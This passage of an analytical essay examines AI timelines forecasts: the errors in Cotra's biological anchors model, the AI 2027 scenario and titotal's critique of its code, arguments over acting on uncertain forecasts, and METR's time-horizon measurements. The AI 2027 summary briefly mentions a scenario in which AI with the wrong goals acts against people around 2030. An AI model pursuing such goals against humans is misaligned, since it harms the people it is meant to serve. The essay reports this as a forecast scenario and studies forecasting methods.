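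A rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor shows how the parts fit together. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020 and that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. By 2040, a dollar would buy about 250 times as much compute as in 2020, and the largest run would cost about $180 billion, enough for roughly 5 × 10^30 FLOP. Better algorithms would have cut the compute required by a factor of a thousand, the most Cotra allowed for this anchor, to 3 × 10^31 FLOP. Developers would still need about six times as much compute as they could buy, and would close that gap in the mid-2040s.

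Cotra repeated this for every anchor, using a range of values for the computation required, and got a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

In August 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040 and raised the probability by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The main reason was that she now thought AI would only have to automate most AI research, rather than most scientific work. If AI made research go ten times faster, ten remaining years of it would take one. It also seemed that a model could learn programming from short episodes, which lowered H. Deep learning had kept improving as models grew, and on some benchmarks it had beaten forecasters' expectations. Cotra had also found that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed.

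She acknowledged that investment and AI itself might speed up research on algorithms, but she included no new measurement of how fast algorithms were improving among her reasons. She also admitted that she had an incentive to revise her view too slowly, since a big revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable.

### Where the error was

Transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived, so nobody can score the date yet, but the inputs can already be scored. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander went through them in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using a report card that John Crox had compiled in 2025 for a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, built that successor, adding the effect of AI speeding up AI research, and got a median of 2043.

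Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, so they more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. They didn't account for training runs getting longer, which was a smaller mistake, but they were badly wrong about algorithms. They assumed that efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. The computation needed for a given result therefore halved in under eight months, rather than in about two years and eight months.

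With all the trends combined, the two had expected effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. After five years, developers had about 230 times as much as the forecast predicted. Alexander describes AGI in the model as about twelve factors of ten away, which takes nearly 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the date moved from 2043 to 2030.

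The 30% is based mainly on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the best of 2012. By 2019 the figure had fallen 44-fold, a halving every 16 months or an efficiency improvement of 68% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model. AlexNet's task was narrow and had a clear benchmark, so large groups of researchers could work directly on reducing the computation it required, but nobody could do that for a transformative model that did not exist. Such a model might also need progress on several separate problems at once.

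These reasons were sensible, but they moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Researchers had already made most of the easy gains on an easy task like AlexNet's, while much room for improvement remained at the frontier. In compounding terms, Cotra's adjustment from 68% down to 30% explains a little under a third of the error, and the rest was already in the AlexNet figure.

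### Would more checking have caught it?

Cotra wrote in the report that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main components, and that she expected many readers to want to change her numbers. Alexander praises her candour but complains that she spent her time on the wrong things.

Testing which inputs mattered most would have supported that complaint. At the growth rate Cotra and Davidson expected, an error of a factor of a thousand in the anchors would move the date by about five years. The error in the growth rate moved it by about ten, and such an error moves the date more the further away the target is. Alexander finds that dropping every anchor except a human-sized brain with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. So the biology, which drew most of the criticism at the time, mattered less than the growth rate, which Cotra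 had looked into only briefly.

Some critics noticed the weakness. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist mainly objected that the model relied on Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, but added that the algorithmic forecast had very little support. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that Cotra had made the model overconfident by using single values for the trends instead of ranges. Ranges would have raised the probability of early dates. The model gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as what Alexander calls the current median.

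It is much less likely that anyone could have found the right value in 2020. Cotra also knew of Katja Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, which Christiano summarised for her as halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even a 13-month halving time means an improvement of only 90% a year, less than half the true rate. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn did guess that algorithms would improve faster, and he thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040, but he had two more years of data.

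Davidson's model is a test of what further review achieves. According to someone who helped build it, the basic model and argument were in place by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking that the results were robust, and published in January 2023. Its rate of algorithmic progress was still far too low. Such review is good at finding mistakes in reasoning, but this mistake was a number that looked reasonable beside the published evidence. A quick sensitivity test in 2020 would have given planners reason to take early dates more seriously, which would have been more useful to them than another year spent on the median.

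### The 2022 tournament

Despite Cotra's mistake, there is some evidence that a detailed model is no worse than the judgement of good forecasters. It comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, whose estimates of extinction risk Narayanan and Kapoor cite. Specialists took part alongside superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. They put probabilities on events over the coming decades and had the chance to persuade one another. The deadlines for some of their questions about AI have since passed.

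Several people reviewed the results in an online discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025). The superforecasters had expected the largest training runs to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Two years before they made those forecasts, Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025, more than three times their figure for 2050. Her spending path turned out about right, so theirs was far too low.

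The superforecasters also had to forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which it did in July 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started the discussion and has written about the dangers of AI for decades, put their probability for 2025 at 1%. Another participant found that 2025 was their 5th percentile, so they had given it at least 5%. Before the event, Christiano had said 8% and Yudkowsky 16%. All of them thought it unlikely, and a single result is only weak evidence for ranking them, though it favours whoever gave the higher probability. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, had separately commissioned forecasts of AI progress, which were also far too low.

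Cotra forecast training costs more accurately than the superforecasters because she had studied spending, which they had mostly not done. Talking to specialists did not give them the same advantage. But her work on spending did not improve her other inputs, and the least accurate input limited the accuracy of the final date.

If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, a much quicker exercise will have predicted the date more accurately than the biological anchors report, which took over a year. In 2017 someone asked eight staff members at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI. That person reported in a copy of Yudkowsky's discussion on another forum that the medians ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle one was 2034. This is weak evidence for quick sketches, though, because the medians spanned 55 years and people have less reason to share old guesses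 that now look foolish.

### Did the report delay useful action?

Yudkowsky opened the discussion by saying he believed that Open Philanthropy had held bad views on AI, including a median timeline of about thirty years, that those views controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them in public at the expense of saner ones. He recalled its staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the views that would decide whether his own organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got money. He asked for any evidence to the contrary. He did not accept a stated 10% chance of AGI by 2036 as a defence, and compared it to a respectable-looking passenger on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that it will go down within the week.

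One researcher whose group had received Open Philanthropy money agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of the organisation's view around 2020. But he thought this had little effect on grants for technical research, because funders usually focus on scenarios where AGI arrives early and their money can make more difference. He said Open Philanthropy saw a real chance of AGI within two decades when almost nobody else did, and put a lot of effort into that case. He added that its staff had refused to tell him their opinions so that grantees wouldn't adjust their own to match. Another participant said that most of its AI safety funding went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's summary implied. Yudkowsky answered that money given "just in case" tends to pay for papers that do more harm than good.

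These are the memories of people who were close to the events and have a stake in how they look. Statements from the time are better evidence:

- In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, publicly put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10%.
- Cotra's release note, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), said that the conclusions did not yet reflect the organisation's "institutional view", and asked readers not to spread its charts widely.
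- Alexander Berger, also of Open Philanthropy, said in *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* that the team responsible for long-term risks was well under its budget because it did not know where to put the money.
- In 2022 Cotra wrote that her shorter timelines should in theory move money towards AI risk, but that the real limit was the staff's capacity to find and assess grants.

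This evidence suggests that an earlier median forecast would not have led funders to spend much more in those years. A median of 2050 didn't justify spending little either, because even for that date, the optimal spending in Cook and Corlouer's model was higher than what funders were then spending.

The evidence for some delay is stronger in recruiting. Cotra expected that the biggest practical effect of moving her forecast to 2040 would be on recruiting for AI safety and policy, where she and others who had made the same change would stress urgency more forcefully. That implies they had been less forceful before. With more recruits, Open Philanthropy might also have had more good projects to fund. No one knows how many people stayed away because of a date in the 2050s, and most people outside this small circle would have thought that date absurdly early.

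Yudkowsky's other evidence is a contest Open Philanthropy held in 2023 for essays that might change its views on AI. He said all the prize money went to arguments for longer timelines or lower risk. A reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* also took the winners as a sign that the organisation would worry less, and was told in reply not to think of the organisation as having a single view. The prizes are some evidence of which arguments the judges found impressive. They came three years after Cotra's report, and can't show that the report had delayed anything.

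Some people defend the report as a counterweight to overconfident early dates. One participant pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic and *AI 2027* had both named 2027, and argued that if such dates proved much too early, Cotra would deserve credit for pushing the other way. That defence has weakened in the year since, now that Lifland and colleagues think a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027. Karnofsky made a more modest defence in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, where he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date. The 2050s have held up well as a rough latest date, but the 8% for 2030 was falsely reassuring.

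The report's best feature is that other people could correct it, because Cotra published her spreadsheet along with the text. Kokotajlo remembers going through it, changing each number to what he thought more accurate, and getting a median of around 2030. He wrote at the time that everyone's timelines should be variations on Cotra's model. Yudkowsky was suspicious of this flexibility. He argued that if the same spreadsheet can give 2030 or 2050, people are choosing the date first and then finding inputs to match. Kokotajlo replied that, as far as he could tell, playing with the model had changed his views rather than his views determining the inputs, though he accepted that intuition still played a central part.

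Yudkowsky is right that a model this flexible was poor evidence for any particular year. But because the model stated the 30% as a separate number, Crox could replace it once there were measurements, and everyone could see how much the date moved. That would have been impossible with an unexplained hunch of 2050. The AI Futures Project still estimates the effective computation that a milestone requires, but now uses METR's time horizons instead of Cotra's comparisons with brains.

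## AI 2027: a forecast published before it was validated

When Cotra released her draft in 2020, she asked readers not to spread its charts widely. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 and promoted it on podcasts. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, accompanied by five research supplements and the code for its simulations.

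Scott Alexander, who had volunteered on the project, summarised the scenario in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research, pass human level around the middle of the year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, both countries cut corners on safety, and machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. If the AI has the wrong goals, it could act against people as early as 2030.

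In the first few weeks, almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website and 166,000 watched an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*. Team members gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine items from Chinese news outlets, forums, blogs and the video site Bilibili. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Vice President Vance mentioned the scenario by name. Kokotajlo's record helped draw attention to the scenario. In 2021 he had published a forecast of the next five years, which Alexander considered right about nearly everything except some dates and a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

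The authors did not expect events to move quite so fast. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and changing it would have required a lot of rewriting. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Many of its details were less likely still. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story.

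The AI 2027 team chose its date before finishing the timelines model that critics later criticized. Kokotajlo has explained that they chose 2027 because it was his median at the time, based on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. The team then wrote the story and the supplements side by side, and mostly used the finished model to check that 2027 was still plausible. They put about 5% as much effort into the model as into the story. Many people commented on drafts of the story, but almost none of them looked at the timelines supplement.

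### The first method: extending the time horizon

Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that supplement with FutureSearch, a forecasting company. They used two models to forecast when a leading AI company would have a Superhuman Coder, then adjusted the results for things the models left out, such as wars and recessions. The table gives medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

| | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
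|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time horizon | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjustment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters added a year to their forecast because governments might intervene, leading companies might stumble, and companies might not make a Superhuman Coder their top priority.

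The first method extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for a Superhuman Coder. Lifland and Jurkovic used the horizon at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time, which was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every three and a half months since the start of 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of 4.5 months, but they disagreed about the horizon a Superhuman Coder needs. Jurkovic's median was a month and a half of working time, and Lifland's was ten years.

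Lifland and Jurkovic were also unsure about the shape of the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long; 45% to growth in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before; and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

A rough calculation shows how much the date depends on whether the doublings speed up. The horizon has to double ten times to grow from 15 minutes to a month and a half, or about 250 working hours. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, this takes 45 months, which is January 2029 if the count starts in April 2025. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes 29 months, which is September 2027. Lifland's ten years of work needs about 16 doublings, or 73 months on the steady curve and 37 on the accelerating one. Lifland's answer is 80 times Jurkovic's, but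 on the accelerating curve this moves the date by only eight months.

The simulation then accounts for AI speeding up AI research. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that half of AI progress in 2024 came from better algorithms and half from more computation, and that AI help speeds up only the algorithms. Lifland's median estimate was that a Superhuman Coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast. Computation would keep growing at its normal pace, so overall AI progress would be the average of 8.5 and 1, or 4.75 times as fast as in 2024. The simulation starts from a speed-up of about 1.1 times and raises it as AI gets closer to the milestone, so even the "exponential" runs are faster than exponential in calendar time.

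### The second method: a benchmark and a list of gaps

Lifland gave more weight to the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks that METR also designed. The forecasters estimated when AI would score 1.5 on it, roughly the level of the best human, and then listed the gaps that would remain. The AI would still have to manage month-long projects, handle codebases of half a million lines, work from a vague description without ready-made tests, juggle several projects at once, learn the work of a specific company, and become much cheaper and faster. They estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, added time for gaps they had not thought of, and applied the research speed-ups to the total.

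Lifland's medians for the gaps add up to about 42 months and FutureSearch's to about 75. They differed most on the gap for working without feedback, where Lifland's median was 6 months and FutureSearch's was 18.

These numbers were based on very little data. For the feedback gap, Lifland guessed that taking away automatic scoring on RE-Bench would set AI back by 1 to 18 months. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 because real work is harder to check than RE-Bench. He then multiplied it by 10% to 50% because AI would already have closed much of the gap by learning to manage long projects. He had the chatbot o3-mini combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and kept the result because it seemed roughly right.

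A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that forecasters have a poor record with this approach, since people keep discovering new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. The reply was that solving earlier benchmarks had more obviously left AI far from superhuman coding. The reply included a concession that people once thought only a general intelligence could master chess, as forecasters now think about coding.

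### What titotal found

titotal, a computational physicist, went through the roughly 300 lines of code in spare time and published the results in June 2025. The main finding was about the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for any number of doublings, however large, stays below

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

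On this curve the time horizon becomes infinite 45 months after the start, in January 2029. The starting horizon does not appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect that date. A Reddit user, Peter Johnson, had already tested this by changing the starting value in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date in the full simulation, which includes the steady and slowing curves, was still mid-2026. The next table shows how changing the starting value affects the time needed to reach Jurkovic's month and a half, before any research speed-ups.

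| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | If each takes 4.5 months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 46 | 206 months | just under 45 months |

Johnson complained that even "a sloth with an abacus" would be a few years from AGI on this curve. The AI Futures Project admitted that its version of the curve was "quick-and-dirty", but said nobody should apply it to such a case. The team argued that doublings get quicker because AI can already handle longer tasks, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

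That is a fair answer about nanoseconds, but from the real starting point, 4.5 months and 10% still imply an infinite horizon by January 2029. With 5% instead of 10%, the limit moves to October 2032. Lifland and Jurkovic had no measurement of this percentage, and the original simulation included no uncertainty about it.

AI 2027 gave four reasons to expect some acceleration. Horizons had been doubling faster since 2024. Long projects require skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which are much the same whether a project lasts one year or two, so going from one year to two might be easier than going from one hour to two. And an AI that was better than people at every task would have an unlimited horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. titotal replied that the recent speed-up could be a one-off, and that AI learns from examples, which are far more plentiful for short tasks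 than for year-long ones. The fourth reason, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, turned out to suggest the opposite, and the authors withdrew it. The remaining reasons make acceleration a reasonable possibility, but they don't support 10% over 3% or 20%.

titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with the past, and it fitted badly. According to the simulation, AI research was about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped it up by 3% to 30%. The main cause was the wrong formula that the authors disclosed in December.

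The write-up of the second method included an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which reached 1.5 between early 2026 and early 2027. Instead of this curve, the simulation used date ranges that the forecasters had chosen themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first alleged that the authors had left these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table, apologised, and withdrew the word "falsehood". titotal still thought that most readers would assume the fitted curve affected the results, and the authors agreed that they had been unclear.

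The authors had also publicised a graph of the time horizon rising steeply to 2027. They had drawn its curve separately from their forecasting model to give a rough idea, and they left out METR's two earliest data points. They meant each doubling to be 15% easier than the last, compared with 10% in the model, but a bug they found months later made the curve rise too steeply in 2025. Alexander and Kokotajlo then cited new AI models that landed near the curve as modest evidence for their forecast. The authors apologised for the graph but pointed out that it rose faster than the model during 2025, so the same results would have looked even better beside the model's actual output.

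Finally, titotal drew six curves and read off when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds. All six arguably fit METR's data, given plausible excuses for ignoring some of it.

| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| Jurkovic's accelerating curve, with research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
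| Steady growth at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration that never becomes infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| An S-curve that levels off at ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of these. With only eleven data points, the forecaster's choice of curve largely determines the date.

### The authors' reply

Lifland had checked the critique for factual errors before it came out. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 under a scheme that rewarded people for finding mistakes, and later paid Johnson the same. They first replied that the critique would not change their median much, then added a note that it might.

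The nine-month error in the speed-up formula was only part of the correction. In a longer reply that December, the forecasters reported that the fixes prompted by titotal and Johnson, along with a few small ones of their own, moved Lifland's median in the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. They still thought faster-than-exponential growth was likely, and wished they had given it more weight. They defended the project as a whole by arguing that nobody had published a better model, that people who refuse to model the future still act on hunches about it, and that others can correct a forecast only if they can see how it was made. They compared the project to a war game about Taiwan, which can help an army prepare even if it doesn't predict the war.

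One reader answered that some models are worse than none. The economist Paul Samuelson's projections of the Soviet economy overtaking America's misled people for years. *Growth in a Time of Debt* also misled people, and governments used it to justify spending cuts before other researchers found an error in its spreadsheet. In both cases, people trusted a hunch more because it came with figures. *AI 2027* carried the same risk. The authors called it a best guess on the front page, but until December the timelines supplement had no prominent warning about how much of it was judgement.

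The dilemma in Ma's third step does not excuse the bug, because running a model backwards takes days at most. The forecasters admitted that they had not tried this before publishing and would have caught the bug if they had. By the reasoning in the emergency-programme example, such a short delay loses almost none of an action's benefit, and this check would have moved the forecast by about nine months. Checks like this are therefore worth doing however short timelines are.

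Publishing early worked well for the slower kinds of checking. Strangers found these problems within about two months, after the people who read the drafts had missed them. titotal had meant to ignore *AI 2027* and looked at the code only because the story kept spreading. But far more people saw the story than saw the corrections. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that real events were moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace, which is closer than anyone would have expected given the state of the model.

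### Whether anyone should act on such a model

titotal had no objection to rough models as an intellectual exercise. The objection was to people "basing life decisions on them", which titotal had seen happen with *AI 2027*. Physicists want a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a good fit to existing data before they rely on it, and this one had neither. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, saying it would only make people overconfident, and advised them to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could "blow up in your face".

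Lifland and Kokotajlo mostly agreed with that advice but thought it was hard to follow without at least vague probabilities. Someone who is extremely uncertain might give each of the next thousand years an equal chance of AGI, or might give some weight to AI company executives who expect it within a few years, and would plan very differently in each case. Lifland's example was a student deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over decades. A student who ignores AGI as too speculative is assuming it is far away.

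Lifland and Kokotajlo are more convincing here, because even robust planning needs a rough judgement of which futures are credible, and titotal never said how likely AGI by 2030 was. But a planner can describe those futures without *AI 2027*'s simulation. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the European think tank CFG, gives policymakers several scenarios to plan for, including one in which AI plateaus. titotal had also written a scenario about mediocre AI in 2035, without presenting it as a forecast.

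Ma admired the critique and had also been suspicious of the accelerating curve, setting its probability to about zero when trying out the code. But Ma thought titotal was criticising the wrong people, because a few readers may have reacted too strongly to *AI 2027* while nearly everyone else was doing nothing. Ma argued that extreme uncertainty about AI has to include a real chance of AGI within one's lifetime, and that doing nothing is not a robust response to that chance. A person who changes nothing is also acting on a model, usually an unstated one in which keeping their current job is the right choice.

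This is a good argument against anyone who treats inaction as the neutral choice. It is less effective against titotal, who had recommended robust plans rather than inaction. It also leaves open which bet is better. If a forecast is bad enough, sticking with a sensible habit may work better than following the forecast.

Ma next compared the consequences of the two possible errors. Acting on short timelines that prove wrong can be embarrassing or damage a career, but failing to act on short timelines that prove right can leave people exposed to mass unemployment or to attacks with weapons that AI helped to build. Ma thought this difference could favour acting.

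For a missed warning, the comparison should count only the harm that action would have prevented, which may be a small part of the disaster. In the emergency-programme example, the government could prevent a loss of 100 by spending 15, so the asymmetry was large. A person who saves more for two years gets some protection against losing a job but does nothing about mass unemployment. The asymmetry is strongest for governments and AI companies, because their actions could prevent much more of the harm.

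### When no middle course exists

Ma's doubts about robust plans in AI governance extend to individual careers. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might immediately go into state politics or build ties with the current administration. Someone who expects it in thirty years would do better to spend a decade gaining expertise in industry or a federal agency, or to do research that pays off later. Someone who tries to prepare for both may do badly at both. Economists call it a corner solution when the best choice is to put everything into one option. Ma concluded that even rough evidence matters a great deal in such cases, because it can change the whole plan.

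For example, suppose a year's work on the short-timelines plan is worth 3 if timelines are short and nothing otherwise, and a year's work on the long-timelines plan is worth 1 if they are long and nothing otherwise. If the probability of short timelines is 20%, the short plan is worth 0.6 on average and the long plan 0.8. At 30%, the short plan is worth 0.9 and the long plan 0.7. The two plans are worth the same at 25%, and splitting the year between them is never better than spending it all on the plan with the higher average value. A forecast that raises someone's probability from 20% to 30% should therefore move their whole year's work from the long plan to the short one.

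This depends on each extra hour being worth as much as the last. Ma defended that assumption on the grounds that so few people work on either plan. If instead the first people to work on a plan achieve the most, so that its value grows with the square root of the effort, a funder should put 36% of its money into the short plan at a probability of 20%, and 62% at 30%. The forecast still affects the split, but the best choice is to fund both plans. Ma's argument is therefore strongest for one person with one career, and weaker for a large funder or the whole field, which can divide people between the plans.

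Corner solutions also strengthen titotal's complaint, because if a small change in probability can reverse a plan, so can a few mistakes in a model. Someone who would switch plans at 40% would have switched at the original model's 55% and should have switched back at the corrected 30%. A government with the 15% threshold from the earlier example would have acted either way. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that even someone who ruled out the accelerating curve but accepted the rest of the model should put the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 above 10%. Such an estimate could fall on either side of 15%, so the government's decision could depend on whether it accepts the curve. Whether a flawed forecast is good enough to act on therefore depends on how far its plausible corrections are from the planner's threshold, which the planner can check without knowing which correction is right.

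### What a false alarm costs in governance

Ma conceded that in governance there is "a potentially strong case" that false alarms do more harm than missed warnings. Officials who act on a warning that proves wrong may lose credibility and be less willing to listen to the next one. Ma didn't think this was obviously true and left the question open.

The emergency-programme example shows how much depends on it. At first the only cost of a false alarm was the 15 units spent on the programme. Now suppose that a false alarm also loses the government trust worth another 15, because it will need public support for a later programme. With a 20% chance of short timelines, acting is worth

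0.2 × 100 − 15 − 0.8 × 15 = −7

where before it was worth 5. The threshold for acting rises from 15% to about 26%. The loss of trust does not have to be as large as the disaster to reverse the decision, because at 20% a false alarm is four times as likely as a true one.

There is a little evidence that such losses are real. According to Marcus, when the authors published later dates, Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been misled. Yet the authors had never given 2027 as their median, and newspapers had muddled the old and new dates, as the AI Futures Project complained. One official's reaction shows that a forecaster can lose credibility well before the forecast date arrives, and over a change that comes from correcting mistakes, but it doesn't show that governments became less willing to act.

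Another reader of the exchange feared a more serious harm, that forecasts of AGI in 2027 would be used to justify a harder American line against China and so make war more likely. *AI 2027* portrays the race between the two countries as a cause of the disaster, but someone who believes its dates and ignores its warnings could conclude that America has to race faster. A planner should count this risk against publicising an early date and against policies that are useful only in a race, but not against measures such as hiring safety inspectors.

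### Which life decisions can be undone

Ma looked for examples of the life decisions that titotal worried about. People reported moving into AI safety work, spending less and saving more, giving their savings to AI safety organisations, and putting off having children, starting a PhD or buying a house. Ma thought all of these were reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible damage if timelines turned out to be long. Ma also defended a talented computer science student who drops out to work on AI safety.

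Most of the list supports Ma. Someone who saves more can spend the money later. A person who changes career can usually change back, with some loss of seniority, and people can start a PhD or buy a house a few years late, though the house may cost more by then. Donors, however, can't get their money back. People who put off having children can change their minds for a few years, but fertility falls with age, and some will wait too long. Whether the student can return after dropping out depends on the university, so a leave of absence is safer.

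Saving more and giving savings away are opposite responses to the same forecast. Someone who expects to lose their job to AI has a reason to save, while someone who expects money to be useless after AGI, or most useful before it, has a reason to give. A more accurate timelines model would not settle which is right, because the answer depends on more than the date.

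## METR: measurements that take months and soon expire

*AI 2027* started from two METR measurements, its time horizon trend and its RE-Bench scores. A forecaster can change a formula in an afternoon, but new measurements need test tasks, staff and often the cooperation of an AI company. METR's work since March 2025 shows roughly how long it takes to check a claim about AI progress and how long the answer stays useful.

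### From a seven-month trend to the top of the scale

METR's first time horizon study had to measure GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs, on the same scale. No benchmark covered that range, so METR combined three. According to Second Thoughts, the easiest consisted of 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, while the hardest, RE-Bench, gives experts eight hours to make progress on a problem. METR timed people on tasks from all three and used those times to place the tasks on a single scale.

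The rise from two seconds to fifty minutes, a factor of 1,500, took six years. That is between ten and eleven doublings, which gives METR's figure of about seven months per doubling. METR's evidence for a faster pace since 2024 came from only six models.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, put growth at tenfold a year on the newer trend, compared with 3.3-fold on the old one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's later estimate of the doubling time as 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That is about sevenfold growth a year, with an interval of about fivefold to elevenfold.

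By then the models were approaching the limit of what the tasks could measure. In December 2025 METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an upper bound of more than 20 hours. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR thought this bound was probably noise from having too little data. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February, and METR first put it at about 14.5 hours, then corrected that to 12 in March. The corrected figure was still twice what Understanding AI gives for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. Also in March, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and could say only that its horizon was at least 16 hours, the upper end of what the tasks could measure.

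METR's success curve shows why horizons near the top of the scale are hard to measure. If an AI has a 50% horizon h of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, its chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours simplifies to h/(h + t). It should therefore succeed on 67% of 8-hour tasks. An AI with a 50% horizon of 32 hours and an equally steep curve should succeed on 80% of them. On ten such tasks, the expected results are 6.7 and 8 successes, and luck alone can easily produce a difference of that size. Longer tasks would separate the two AIs better.

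Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that policymakers shouldn't worry whether the true figure is 12 or 16 hours, because the slope of the trend matters more than its current value. That is sensible advice as long as METR can measure the slope, but once models reach the limit of the tasks, METR can't tell whether the trend is speeding up or slowing down either. The slope had also changed before. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have put a 16-hour horizon in about August 2027, but it came seventeen months earlier.

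METR's next major update came on 20 November 2026, eight months after the Mythos Preview test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in the rest of its title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If the horizon had kept doubling every 129 days, it would have grown from 16 hours to about 59 hours in those eight months. Timing one person on one task of that length takes a week and a half of full-time work. The new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Estimating is quicker than timing, but it makes the scale depend more on judgement.

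The update also includes tasks that a computer can't mark automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have made the fastest gains in coding and mathematics, where they can train a model on answers that a program checks. This kind of training is harder for work like choosing a research direction, where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to show.

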